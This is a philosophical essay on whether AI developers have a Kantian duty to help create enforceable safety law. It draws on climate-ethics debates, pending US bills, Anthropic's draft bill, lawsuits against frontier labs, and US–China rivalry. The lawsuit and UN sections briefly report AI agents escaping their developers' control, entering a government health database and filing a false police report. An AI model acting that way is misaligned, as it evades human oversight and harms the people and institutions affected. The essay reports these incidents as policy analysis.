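A right to contest a developer's decisions is worth little unless somebody has the authority to judge complaints. On the third view of developer L's problem, L's main duty is therefore to help create that authority.

The best case for this view is that L can recognize a duty to help establish law without first settling how much restraint it owes. L, R and the public affect one another without a common judge, and Kant's postulate of public right commands people in that condition to leave it. Restraint by L alone also achieves less than a rule would. If L waits, the nurse is safe from L's untested model only because L happens to be careful, and she is no safer from R's. An enforceable testing standard would cover both companies, so L could meet it without risking its lead.

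The claim that AI developers have a duty to build enforceable rules is an inference from Kant's postulate. But philosophers of climate change have worked on a similar question for two decades, and their answers help show what such a duty could and could not excuse.

### Instead of restraint, or as well as it

This view has two versions. On the substitution version, L may launch now as long as it works for common rules. On the addition version, L must work for common rules and also hold back in the meantime.

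Kant's text supports addition wherever L might injure people. §42 of the *Doctrine of Right* may seem to favour substitution because it pairs the release from forbearance with the command to establish law, but the release covers only possessions, and only between parties who have refused each other assurance. Kant also lists the duty to enter a lawful condition alongside the duty to wrong no one, and nowhere says that the first cancels the second. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he forbids states to use treachery even while they have no common judge. Substitution is more plausible for what L and R owe each other. If L holds back merely as a courtesy to R, it may stop, provided it is ready to accept a rule that binds both.

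### Johnson on the commons

The best-known argument for substitution is in Johnson's *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003). In a tragedy of the commons, many independent users together ruin a shared resource that none of them would damage alone. Johnson uses Garrett Hardin's example of herders on a common pasture. A herder who adds an animal gains its full value, which Johnson sets at 1, but bears only 1/X of the cost, where X is the number of animals on the pasture. If she removes an animal, she loses 1 and gains 1/X. With 200 animals on the pasture, she loses 200 times what she gains, and another herder may use the grass she saved.

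Most people, according to Johnson, think the herder should still cut her herd to a size that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. He calls this answer Kantian and rejects it. He argues that the only reason to cut the herd is to save the pasture, and that she cannot reasonably expect to save it by acting alone. In his view, her duty is to work for a collective agreement and to keep to it once it exists. The label "Kantian" is a little misleading, because Johnson's own conclusion is close to Kant's *Doctrine of Right*, while the answer he rejects is closer to Kant's test of universal law.

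Johnson points out that his argument does not apply where one user can do the damage alone. L's faulty model could shut down a hospital without help from R, so L cannot use the argument to justify skipping its tests. The argument fits the pace of AI development better. If AI is dangerous partly because it advances faster than laws and safety research, no single release creates that danger, and a rival can soon take whatever lead a cautious company gives up. Johnson's reasoning might therefore excuse L from slowing its research unilaterally, but not from checking whether its model is safe to release.

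Johnson also considers a harder case, in which villagers throw pebbles onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent person, though no single pebble hurts the victim. A dictator pays for each pebble thrown, so if a decent villager refuses to throw hers, someone greedier will. A developer who says that a rival would release the same model anyway is making much the same point. Johnson thinks the reward does little to excuse the throwers, though a threat to their lives or families would excuse them more. In his view, the most important consideration is that people already agree not to contribute to killing the innocent, whereas herders have no agreement yet about the pasture. Developers work in a society that has the agreement about killing, even if it has none about the pace of research.

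One AI developer's restraint may also be less futile than one herder's. Johnson is most pessimistic where the users of a commons are very numerous and cannot easily communicate. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their leaders read one another's announcements. But Johnson also expects users to behave like his herders when much of the damage falls on third parties or when restraint threatens a company's survival. Much of the damage from AI development does fall on third parties, and developers often say that restraint would threaten their survival.

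Each company can leave the work of organising to others, but Johnson argues that this doesn't make organising as futile as restraint. His reason is that nobody can take the benefits of organising in the way that a herder takes the grass her neighbour saved. If L persuades Congress to require testing, R gains from the rule but has to obey it. AI companies face an obstacle that Johnson's herders don't, since companies that agree with each other to slow down may break antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt to remove this obstacle. But American antitrust law generally leaves companies free to petition the government together, so L has another reason to seek legislation rather than a private pact.

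Johnson calls the duty to organise imperfect in Kant's sense, because nobody can specify how much time and effort a person must give to it. This seems to conflict with Kant's treatment of the postulate as a duty of right, which others may enforce. The conflict largely disappears if the duty has two parts. The first requires L to submit to a fair common rule and not to prevent one, which is definite enough to enforce. The second requires L to try to persuade legislators, and how much it must do is a matter of judgment.

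Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees with Johnson but adds another basis for the duty to organise. Each user has a duty to take reasonable precautions against harm, and when the harm arises only from many users' combined actions, this means trying to establish a collective solution. If Kahn is right, a developer that ignores legislation is more like a driver who never checks the brakes than someone who gives too little to charity.

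### Integrity and sincerity

Marion Hourdequin replied to Johnson in 2010 that people who campaign for climate policy should also reduce their own emissions. Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, quotes Hourdequin's view that integrity recommends "congruence between one’s actions and positions at the personal and political level". Hourdequin also argues that personal restraint shows others that a commitment is sincere. Hedberg compares a wasteful climate activist to a plantation owner who calls for abolition while keeping slaves.

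Johnson had already accepted part of this in 2003. He thought restraint could help organisers, since many people think it hypocritical to demand changes one has not made oneself. He also thought pioneers could discover what works. In a later reply to Hourdequin, he accepted an obligation to make limited reductions to support organising, but not to cut as much as a fair scheme would require of everyone. Hourdequin (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, went further, arguing that unilateral reductions can change the structure of a collective problem because cooperation is much easier among people who expect others to reciprocate.

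Their remaining disagreement is partly about facts, and the case of AI developers favours Hourdequin. Almost nobody notices when a commuter gives up her car. But if L finishes its tests and publishes the method and the cost, R and every interested legislator will hear of it, and R can no longer say that such tests are impractical. L's waiting would still not prove that R will wait next time.

Hedberg allows an exception that developers might want to use. Al Gore may fly around the country to warn people about climate change because his flights are part of an effort to reduce emissions on a much larger scale. Anthropic has given a similar reason for building frontier models. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the company's long-standing theory that a leading AI company gains access to policymakers in Washington and can use it to argue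 for adequate policy. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Gore's flights posed little danger by themselves, and they would have been harder to defend if he had used his speeches to ask for weaker limits.

Integrity belongs to ethics, and nobody may force L to have it. But Hedberg notices that the argument also works in reverse, from someone's personal conduct to a matching political commitment. A company that has paused its own training for safety reasons has some reason to support a law that would make others pause in the same circumstances.

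### How much the duty may cost

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls defends a natural duty of justice, which people have whether or not they have agreed to anything. They must comply with just institutions that apply to them, and they must help to establish just institutions where none exist, at least when this requires little sacrifice. The second requirement resembles Kant's postulate, but Kant does not limit the sacrifice. He would require the farmer Bernd to accept a court even if Bernd expected to lose his best field there.

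Cripps (2020), in *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, sets a limit between these two. She argues that individuals should make reasonable sacrifices to promote fair and effective progress on climate change, acting with other motivated people. Each person should work out what the various groups need, then consider her own skills and influence, allow for others' mistakes and adapt as circumstances change. The duty includes reducing one's own footprint and campaigning. Cripps mentions the chief executive of a large company as someone who can achieve more than most people with the same personal sacrifice.

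A limit on how much L must sacrifice gives it less of an excuse than it might seem to. The main risk of holding back alone is that R may overtake L, and a rule that also binds R removes most of that risk. L would still pay for tests and inspections, and it might lose money if a regulator blocked its model. But if L cannot afford to follow a rule that also binds its rivals, competition is not the reason it cannot afford safety.

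The limit matters more for employees, who can lose their careers by speaking out. In *Corporations’ Duties in a Changing Climate*, Collins defends weighty and demanding duties for large corporations. She focuses on them rather than individuals partly because it is hard to show that one person's emissions make a difference. The case is easier still for large AI developers, since each can plainly affect both the technology and the law. Collins adds that even outsiders may have duties to press companies to fulfil theirs.

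### What would discharge L's duty

L cannot legislate, so it can fulfil its duty even if Congress passes nothing. Its actions must amount to a genuine readiness to live under law, and Kant's argument suggests four tests of this readiness.

L should support a binding rule that also constrains L. Under Kant's principle of innate equality, L may not ask R to accept a limit that L would not accept itself. If the rule only requires what L already does, supporting it shows little readiness to submit. L should also accept inspection by people it does not control, because a party that judges its own compliance is still in the state of nature in every important respect.

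While no law exists, L can publish a conditional commitment, for example to finish specified tests before every release if R does the same and both let a common inspector check. The offer gives R no guarantee, but it removes R's excuse that nobody has offered to reciprocate. L must keep testing even if R declines, because it owes the tests to the public.

Finally, L must not obstruct. It may argue against a badly drafted bill and propose a better one, but it would be obstructing if it always found the current bill defective. In an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:381), Kant says that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their principle could not be made public without defeating itself. A company that praises regulation in public and blocks it in private would fail Kant's test.

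People in a company can carry out different parts of this duty. L itself can open its offices to inspectors, publish commitments and instruct its lobbyists. Its executives decide those instructions, and they can also testify and spend their own money, so an executive cannot fully separate a personal campaign donation from the company's stated policy. An engineer cannot bind L, but can object internally, refuse to certify an unfinished test or give legislators evidence they would not otherwise see. Engineers have not failed in their duty if L ignores them, but L's executives can hardly use that excuse for their lobbyists, whom they instruct.

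### The bills before Congress

In early December, members of Congress had three serious proposals that L could support or oppose. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

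The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its original version grew out of a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which industry, civil society and labour groups had opposed, as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill, from Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

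The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would address the part of the problem that most resembles Johnson's pasture.

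By the four tests, L's support for the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act would be better evidence of its readiness than support for the FRONTIER Act, because under those two L would give up more of its power to judge its own case. This does not mean L must endorse every clause. A company could reasonably think that limits on capability growth are unworkable, or that independent testers would be more competent than officials.

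Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. The delay is a serious problem for the substitution version, because L could campaign sincerely for the bill, see it passed, and still release several untested models before the evaluators started work. If one of those models shut down the nurse's hospital, L's help in protecting her from later models would do her little good.

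The bills are more likely to pass than they would have been a year earlier. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This weakens a developer's excuse that it must race because law is politically impossible, although the developer cannot be sure that any of these bills will pass.

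### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic is the most detailed test of a developer's conduct because it wrote its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

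Hashim explains why safety advocates objected. Evaluators would certify themselves without having to meet any standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed in 2025.

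Some of these provisions are easier to defend on Kantian grounds than the critics allow. Kant wants public law to replace private choice, and an official who can halt a company at will exercises something close to private choice. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. A court that hears both sides is a reasonable protection against such arbitrary power. A threshold for emergency intervention does not permit a company to injure 49 people, and replacing several state rules with one national rule is not objectionable in itself.

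But the draft would have let developers choose and pay evaluators who were not bound by a common standard. This is like Anna offering Bernd a court and then picking the judge herself. The instruction to weigh only the harms of blocking also favours one party before the case begins. The draft would also have overridden the states and given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models. Only a new act of Congress could then have strengthened the rules, which is a strange choice for a company that expects its technology to change very quickly.

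In Anthropic's defence, a spokesperson told Politico that the draft reflected a framework the company had publicly advocated since June. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act then had. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the text. The episode shows why a company's sincere support for regulation is a poor guide to whether it will write a fair rule, but it does not show that Anthropic opposes law.

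Cripps warns that groups that share an aim can set it back by campaigning for incompatible solutions. Anthropic's draft may have carried this risk. If Congress had passed it, supporters of stronger bills would have had to start again with the state laws already gone.

### Cheap advocacy and political money

A company risks little by supporting regulation that nobody expects to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first global AI safety summit, before the American government turned against regulation. The MONITOR Act would now create a licensing system, and OpenAI's response to it will show better than its earlier advocacy did whether the company is ready to accept enforceable rules. In September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most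 supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but a company can support talks without committing to any particular rule.

Lobbying records are of limited help. American companies must report each quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Reports of lobbying on the newest bills are not due until January.

Political donations reveal somewhat more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political action committee started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that Brockman has since joined Sam Altman in calling for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". The two positions are compatible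 if he wants strong national rules, but opposing state laws before a national law exists leaves developers with fewer rules in the meantime. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This is stronger evidence than a speech because it cost money, though the company still circulated a weak bill later that year. Transformer's reporting suggests that AI money in the 2028 elections will far exceed what the industry spent on the midterms.

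Johnson does not expect companies to take costly environmental measures voluntarily if doing so would put them at a competitive disadvantage. He condemns only firms that oppose agreements that would hold all competitors to the same rules. The same distinction seems right for AI developers, except that they also have duties of care that apply even without an agreement. Johnson adds that a company that prepares early for a rule loses money if others then defeat it. Obstruction therefore harms careful rivals as well as the public, and makes those rivals less likely to prepare next time.

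### Who may speak for everyone

Self-interest does not by itself discredit a company's proposal. Right concerns conduct, not motives, and Kant says in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:366) that even a nation of devils could establish a state if they were intelligent enough. Each devil would want laws for the others but secretly want to exempt himself, so the constitution must prevent such exemptions. A testing standard may be a good one even if L supports it only because L expects to comply more cheaply than R.

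Whether the rule's content is just is a separate question. Kant holds in his essay on theory and practice (8:297) that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, giving the example of a hereditary ruling class. A licence that only today's largest developers could obtain, whatever a newcomer's safety record, would raise a similar objection. This test catches only gross unfairness, because a people could agree to many rules that slightly favour incumbents. To identify those rules, legislators need advice from people whom L does not pay.

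A deeper objection is that L has no authority to speak for the omnilateral will. L is a private company, and if it wrote the law that binds the nurse, she would still be subject to L's choice. This objection is correct, but it only limits how L may fulfil its duty. L can supply evidence, propose a text and consent in advance to being bound. Legislators who answer to the nurse as well as to L have to decide, and L has to accept their decision even if it is stricter than the one it asked for. L may still argue that the rule is mistaken while obeying it.

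## Whether AI developers are in a state of nature

The case of L and R assumes that the two companies share no law on when to release a model, but two American companies share many other laws. If R's engineers stole L's model weights, L would sue, and so would the nurse's hospital if L's model shut it down. Kant defines the state of nature as a condition without a public court that can settle disputes about rights, and California has such courts.

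A developer that appeals to Kant's argument therefore has to show either that those courts cannot settle the disputes that matter or that its important rivals are in countries where those courts have no power.

### A gap in the law or the absence of law

A legal system can have gaps and still be a legal system. In Kant's example, a servant whose wages have lost their value has a fair complaint that no judge can act on, but Kant does not suggest that the servant and his employer are back in the state of nature. Similarly, a town may have no speed limit for a new kind of vehicle, but its courts can still make a careless driver pay for running someone over.

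If the missing AI rules are a gap of this kind, Kant's argument does not release L. It releases a party only when that party has nobody to rely on except the other, whereas L and R have a court that can protect their possessions and a legislature that can add the missing rule. L must obey the existing law even if it thinks the legislature has done its job badly, because Kant forbids citizens to resist by force (6:319–320). L may still complain in public, since Kant's essay on theory and practice calls "freedom of the pen" the only safeguard of the people's rights (8:304).

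If AI developers are under no law, they have to found a common authority and not merely petition an existing one. Until they do, Kant releases each of them from the duty to leave the others' possessions alone if the others give no assurance that they will do the same.

Real cases may not fit neatly into either category. Varden's later view that a free country can contain pockets of lawlessness suggests a third possibility. Courts may handle ordinary injuries caused by AI well even though no public body has decided how much risk of catastrophe a company may impose. Asking whether a judge could decide each kind of dispute under existing law helps show whether this describes the United States.

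### Crime, negligence and defective products

Courts can plainly decide some disputes. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that state prosecutors had subpoenaed OpenAI after a shooting in which ChatGPT allegedly advised the attacker on weapons, timing and location. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources. A prosecutor may find it hard to prove a crime, but both sides will have to accept the result.

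Private claims usually rest on negligence or product liability. In a negligence case, the nurse would have to show that L owed her a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and caused her injury as a result. Under product liability, a seller can be liable for a dangerous design or a missing warning, and for some defects even if it was careful. Courts have only begun to decide when AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Tech Justice Law lists this case among several against AI and social media companies.

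In American negligence law, what rivals do is evidence of reasonable care, but it does not set the standard. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So at least in principle, a developer cannot excuse its testing merely by showing that its rivals test no more than it does, and the nurse's claim against L is no weaker when R becomes careless.

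In a later case Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if they omit a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that waiting three months would cost L $500 million and give it a 1% chance of catching a fault that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected saving is $1 billion, so L should wait. It is debatable whether L could count sales lost to R as part of the cost, since R would gain much of what L lost. A Kantian would also object to deciding what people owe one another by adding up costs and benefits. The larger practical problem is that nobody knows how likely L is to catch such a fault by waiting.

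Liability law has other limits. Courts normally award damages for injuries, not for exposure to risk, so the nurse would have to wait until the fault caused an injury. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, she would have to prove which model he used and that he could not have made the pathogen without it.

The most serious limit on existing law's protection is the size of the possible harm. The remedy Ripstein relies on, making the wrongdoer replace what he took, works for a pen or a hospital's computers. But according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite. A court cannot enforce a remedy that nobody can pay, and no remedy can help people who have died. Existing law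 therefore protects the public fairly well against moderate injuries but very little against the disasters that the companies themselves describe.

### The suit to stop frontier development

A court might be able to fill the gap by acting before the harm occurs. On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

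The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and lets courts order a company to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful. Two concern attempts to build AI that improves itself and artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the public at large.

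Their evidence includes many incidents from this year, such as AI agents gaining access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves, which is presumably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response.

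In one respect, the suit is strong evidence against the claim that American developers are in a state of nature. The nonprofits believe that the companies are endangering everyone alive, and they have responded by asking a public judge to decide the matter. The companies have to answer. An order would also bind five rivals at once, so none could complain that it was being restrained while the others raced ahead.

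But the judge would have to supply much of the law. Kant compares the powers of a state to the steps of a syllogism (§45), in which the legislature supplies the general law and the court draws the conclusion for a particular case. A court has a law to apply if L hacks a hospital, but it has little law to apply when deciding whether a 1% chance of disaster makes training a model "unfair". Judges do develop general standards over time, as Hand did with the tugboats, so this isn't a decisive objection. Still, one judge's view of tolerable risk to the whole world is a poor substitute for a rule that the public had some part in making. If the suit fails for this reason, its failure will show that the legislature has left a gap in the law, not that L is innocent.

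Other cases raise the problem of singling out one company. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development*, 2026). This is a reasonable proposal for legislation, and Kant's idea of innate equality supports it. But it is a bad defence in court, because a driver cannot escape a claim for careless driving by pointing out that nobody has sued the other drivers.

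Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and much of the same text but filed separately. Eight courts could therefore give different answers about what OpenAI must do, which would reproduce on a small scale the indeterminacy that Kant wanted public law to remove.

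The antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown agreement raises a further difficulty for L. The subscribers who brought it object only to rivals agreeing on restraint among themselves, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. If they are right, L lacks assurance from R partly because the law forbids R to give it. The Associated Press quotes Senator Josh Hawley as saying that "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption. This gives L and R a legitimate grievance against a legislature, but people in a state of nature have no legislature.

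For American companies, then, the missing rules are best understood as an unusually dangerous gap within a lawful condition. L cannot claim the release that Kant gives to people without courts. It can say that existing law does not specify how much catastrophic risk a company may impose, but this is a reason to seek such a rule, not to act as though any amount were permitted.

### Kant's right of nations

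Suppose now that R is based in Shanghai. An American court cannot stop R from training a model there, and no legislature makes law for both companies. Kant discusses this situation in the part of the *Doctrine of Right* on the right of nations (§§53–61).

Kant holds that states stand towards one another as people do without a common law (§54, 6:344). They are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because the stronger can do as it likes. He judges states that are content with this as he judges individuals, and says neighbouring states ought to leave the condition. Until they do, whatever they acquire from one another by war is only provisionally theirs (§61, 6:350). In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he mocks Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel, who wrote on international law, as "sorry comforters" (8:355). He says governments quote them to justify wars, but no government has ever given up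 a war because of them, since states have no common power to enforce what these writers wrote.

Kant says that, according to reason, states can leave lawlessness only by accepting public coercive laws and forming a growing state of nations that finally includes everyone (8:357). But since states do not want a world republic, he proposes a "negative surrogate", a league that prevents war and gradually expands. The league has no sovereign power over its members. In the *Doctrine of Right* he adds that members may leave it, so they must renew it from time to time (§54), and he contrasts it with the United States, whose constitution does not let the states dissolve the union (§61).

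Kant gives several reasons for not forcing states into anything stronger. Individuals in a state of nature have no lawful constitution, but states already have one internally and have therefore "outgrown" the right of others to compel them (8:355–356). He also fears that a single power ruling the world would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows (8:367).

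Many readers think Kant is inconsistent. Jürgen Habermas objected that a league without coercive power can rely only on its members' good intentions to hold it together, and Kant had argued that good intentions are not enough.

Pauline Kleingeld, a philosopher who works on Kant's political thought, defends him in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004). On her reading, Kant never gives up the ideal of a world federation with power to enforce its laws, and he proposes the league as a first step towards it. He rejects only forcing states to join. Stronger states that forced a people into a federation would impose their own idea of right on people who already govern themselves, and might destroy a better constitution than the one they offered. Bernd has no such constitution to lose when Anna makes him accept a court. States still have a duty to move towards a federation, but they must do so voluntarily.

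Kleingeld's reading fits both of Kant's statements better than the alternatives do, and it explains why the comparison between people and states fails here. It leaves a practical problem, because a state that never volunteers stays outside the law and nobody is permitted to do much about it. Kant admits in §61 that perpetual peace cannot be fully achieved, but he thinks states can keep getting closer to it.

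We can fairly safely infer from Kant that his reason for not forcing states to submit to a common law does not protect companies. An AI developer is not a people with its own legislature and courts, so binding it by law against its will does not destroy anyone's self-government.

### The United States and China

American officials often cite competition with China as a reason not to restrain American companies. According to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, the Trump administration declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation because it feared making the country less able to compete. This is the same argument as the one for release, applied to countries instead of L and R.

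The comparison with a state of nature is stronger between countries than between American companies, because the United States and China lack a common authority. They also disagree about whether to create one. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The most the two governments had agreed on by then was a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, which affirmed that humans and not AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They appointed no one to check compliance.

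The Security Council took up the danger again in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their developers' control. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped to found modern AI, told its members that the companies admitted to catastrophic risks but said they were locked in a race. Altman and Amodei also spoke. The Council is the nearest thing the world has to a common enforcer, but the United States and China can each veto its binding decisions, so neither would have to accept a ruling against itself. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in October 400 scientists called for an international AI regulator and for breaches involving AI to be made public. A duty to disclose breaches would suit a league of Kant's kind, since states could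 accept it without giving anyone power over their territory. A regulator that could shut down a data centre in the United States or China would be much closer to his federation.

Bengio has compared the present choice to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. He says the plan failed because neither side would stop racing first. The details support this. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once inspections were working, and they wanted no country to be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. Each side was asking the other to go without assurance for a while, and both might have done the same even with better intentions.

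In §56 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that a menacing increase in one state's power wrongs weaker states even before the stronger state acts, and that in a state of nature they may attack it. A government whose rival has pulled far ahead in AI could read this as permission to sabotage the rival's data centres. But in *Toward Perpetual Peace* Kant rejects the same policy, because a state that announced such a policy would provoke the stronger power to strike first (8:384). The two passages are hard to reconcile. The second is the better guide for AI, because fear of sabotage would give the leader a reason to work faster and in secret.

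Even a real state of nature between governments does not release L from its obligations. The public should decide, through its government, how much risk Americans bear for the sake of a lead over China. Congress could decide whether a three-month testing rule is worth the ground American companies might lose to Chinese ones. L has no standing to make that decision for the nurse by citing China and launching early. China's refusal to bind itself also does not cancel what the American government owes its own people, just as R's refusal does not cancel what L owes the public.

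Kant says in §43 that if law is missing at any of three levels (within a state, between states, or between states and foreigners), the structure at the other levels must eventually collapse (6:311). A government that expects to lose a dangerous contest will be tempted to exempt its developers from its own laws, and a country that falls far enough behind may lose the power to protect anyone. International lawlessness therefore makes domestic rules harder to maintain. But Kant concludes that people must build law at all three levels, not that they may abandon one because another is unfinished.

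### Whether a developer can avoid the others

Kant's command to enter a lawful condition applies only to people who cannot avoid one another. Anna and Bernd need land, and on a finite earth they will always be somebody's neighbours. L is in a different position, because nobody has to train frontier models. L could stop training them, sell software based on older models, and leave frontier development to R and the others.

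This weakens a company's claim that competition leaves it no choice. Leaving may be very expensive for L, but it entered the race and stays in it for its own purposes. A company that gave up frontier development would be like the hermit, who can avoid wronging anyone without founding a court.

L's freedom to leave the race does not by itself remove its duty to support common rules. If L leaves, it no longer has to compete with R, but R's models can still affect it. L's former engineers will still use hospitals and banks that R's model might disrupt. The nurse has even less choice, since she never entered the race. The developers and everyone their models can reach therefore cannot avoid one another. The incidents in the Public Citizen complaint involved a university library in New Mexico, a police department in Philadelphia and a database in Australia, so it is hard to think of anyone out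 of reach. Kant observed in 1795 that peoples were so closely connected that a violation of right in one place was felt everywhere (8:360).

In Kant's note on lawless neighbours, Anna may require Bernd to accept a common law or leave her vicinity. If the nurse could make the same demand of L, moving L's data centres to another country would not be enough, because that would not help her. L could leave her vicinity only by ceasing to build models that might reach her, or by containing them so well that they could not. Selling its chips and unfinished model to R would not count as leaving either, because the same danger would continue under R. This application is an inference from Kant, but it implies fairly clearly that a developer must either leave in this sense or submit to law.

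### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Employees can leave the competition even when their company does not. On October 8, 2026, Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He wrote that for years he had ignored warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing research he loved, and he asked them to consider whether they were doing the same.

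He mainly argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each American company's claim that only it can be trusted to get there first. He thinks no company and neither country is ready to build such AI safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time.

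Several people had already left. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained moving to METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, by saying that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, told *Time* that colleagues had accepted the race with something close to resignation and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible (quoted by Bengio). Some who stayed share the worry. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key Anthropic staff publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

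Bengio concedes the best argument for staying, which is that people inside a company have far more information and resources than outsiders. Others had already acted on a similar thought, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Someone has to do that work as long as the company exists, and it may go worse if everyone who worries about safety refuses to do it. Bengio openly acknowledges that he has an interest in the outcome, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and needs researchers, but this does not make his argument wrong.

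Whether an engineer should stay at L depends on what she can do there. Suppose that ten engineers must approve L's safety tests, and that L cannot launch if any one of them refuses. A careful engineer then protects the nurse by staying. But if L's executives can overrule the engineers, she may only be making an unsafe launch look respectable, and would do more good at an organisation like METR or by telling legislators what she knows. Bengio's advice therefore seems right only for an engineer who can be overruled. It is hard to apply because people who love their work have a motive to believe that they can stop a launch.

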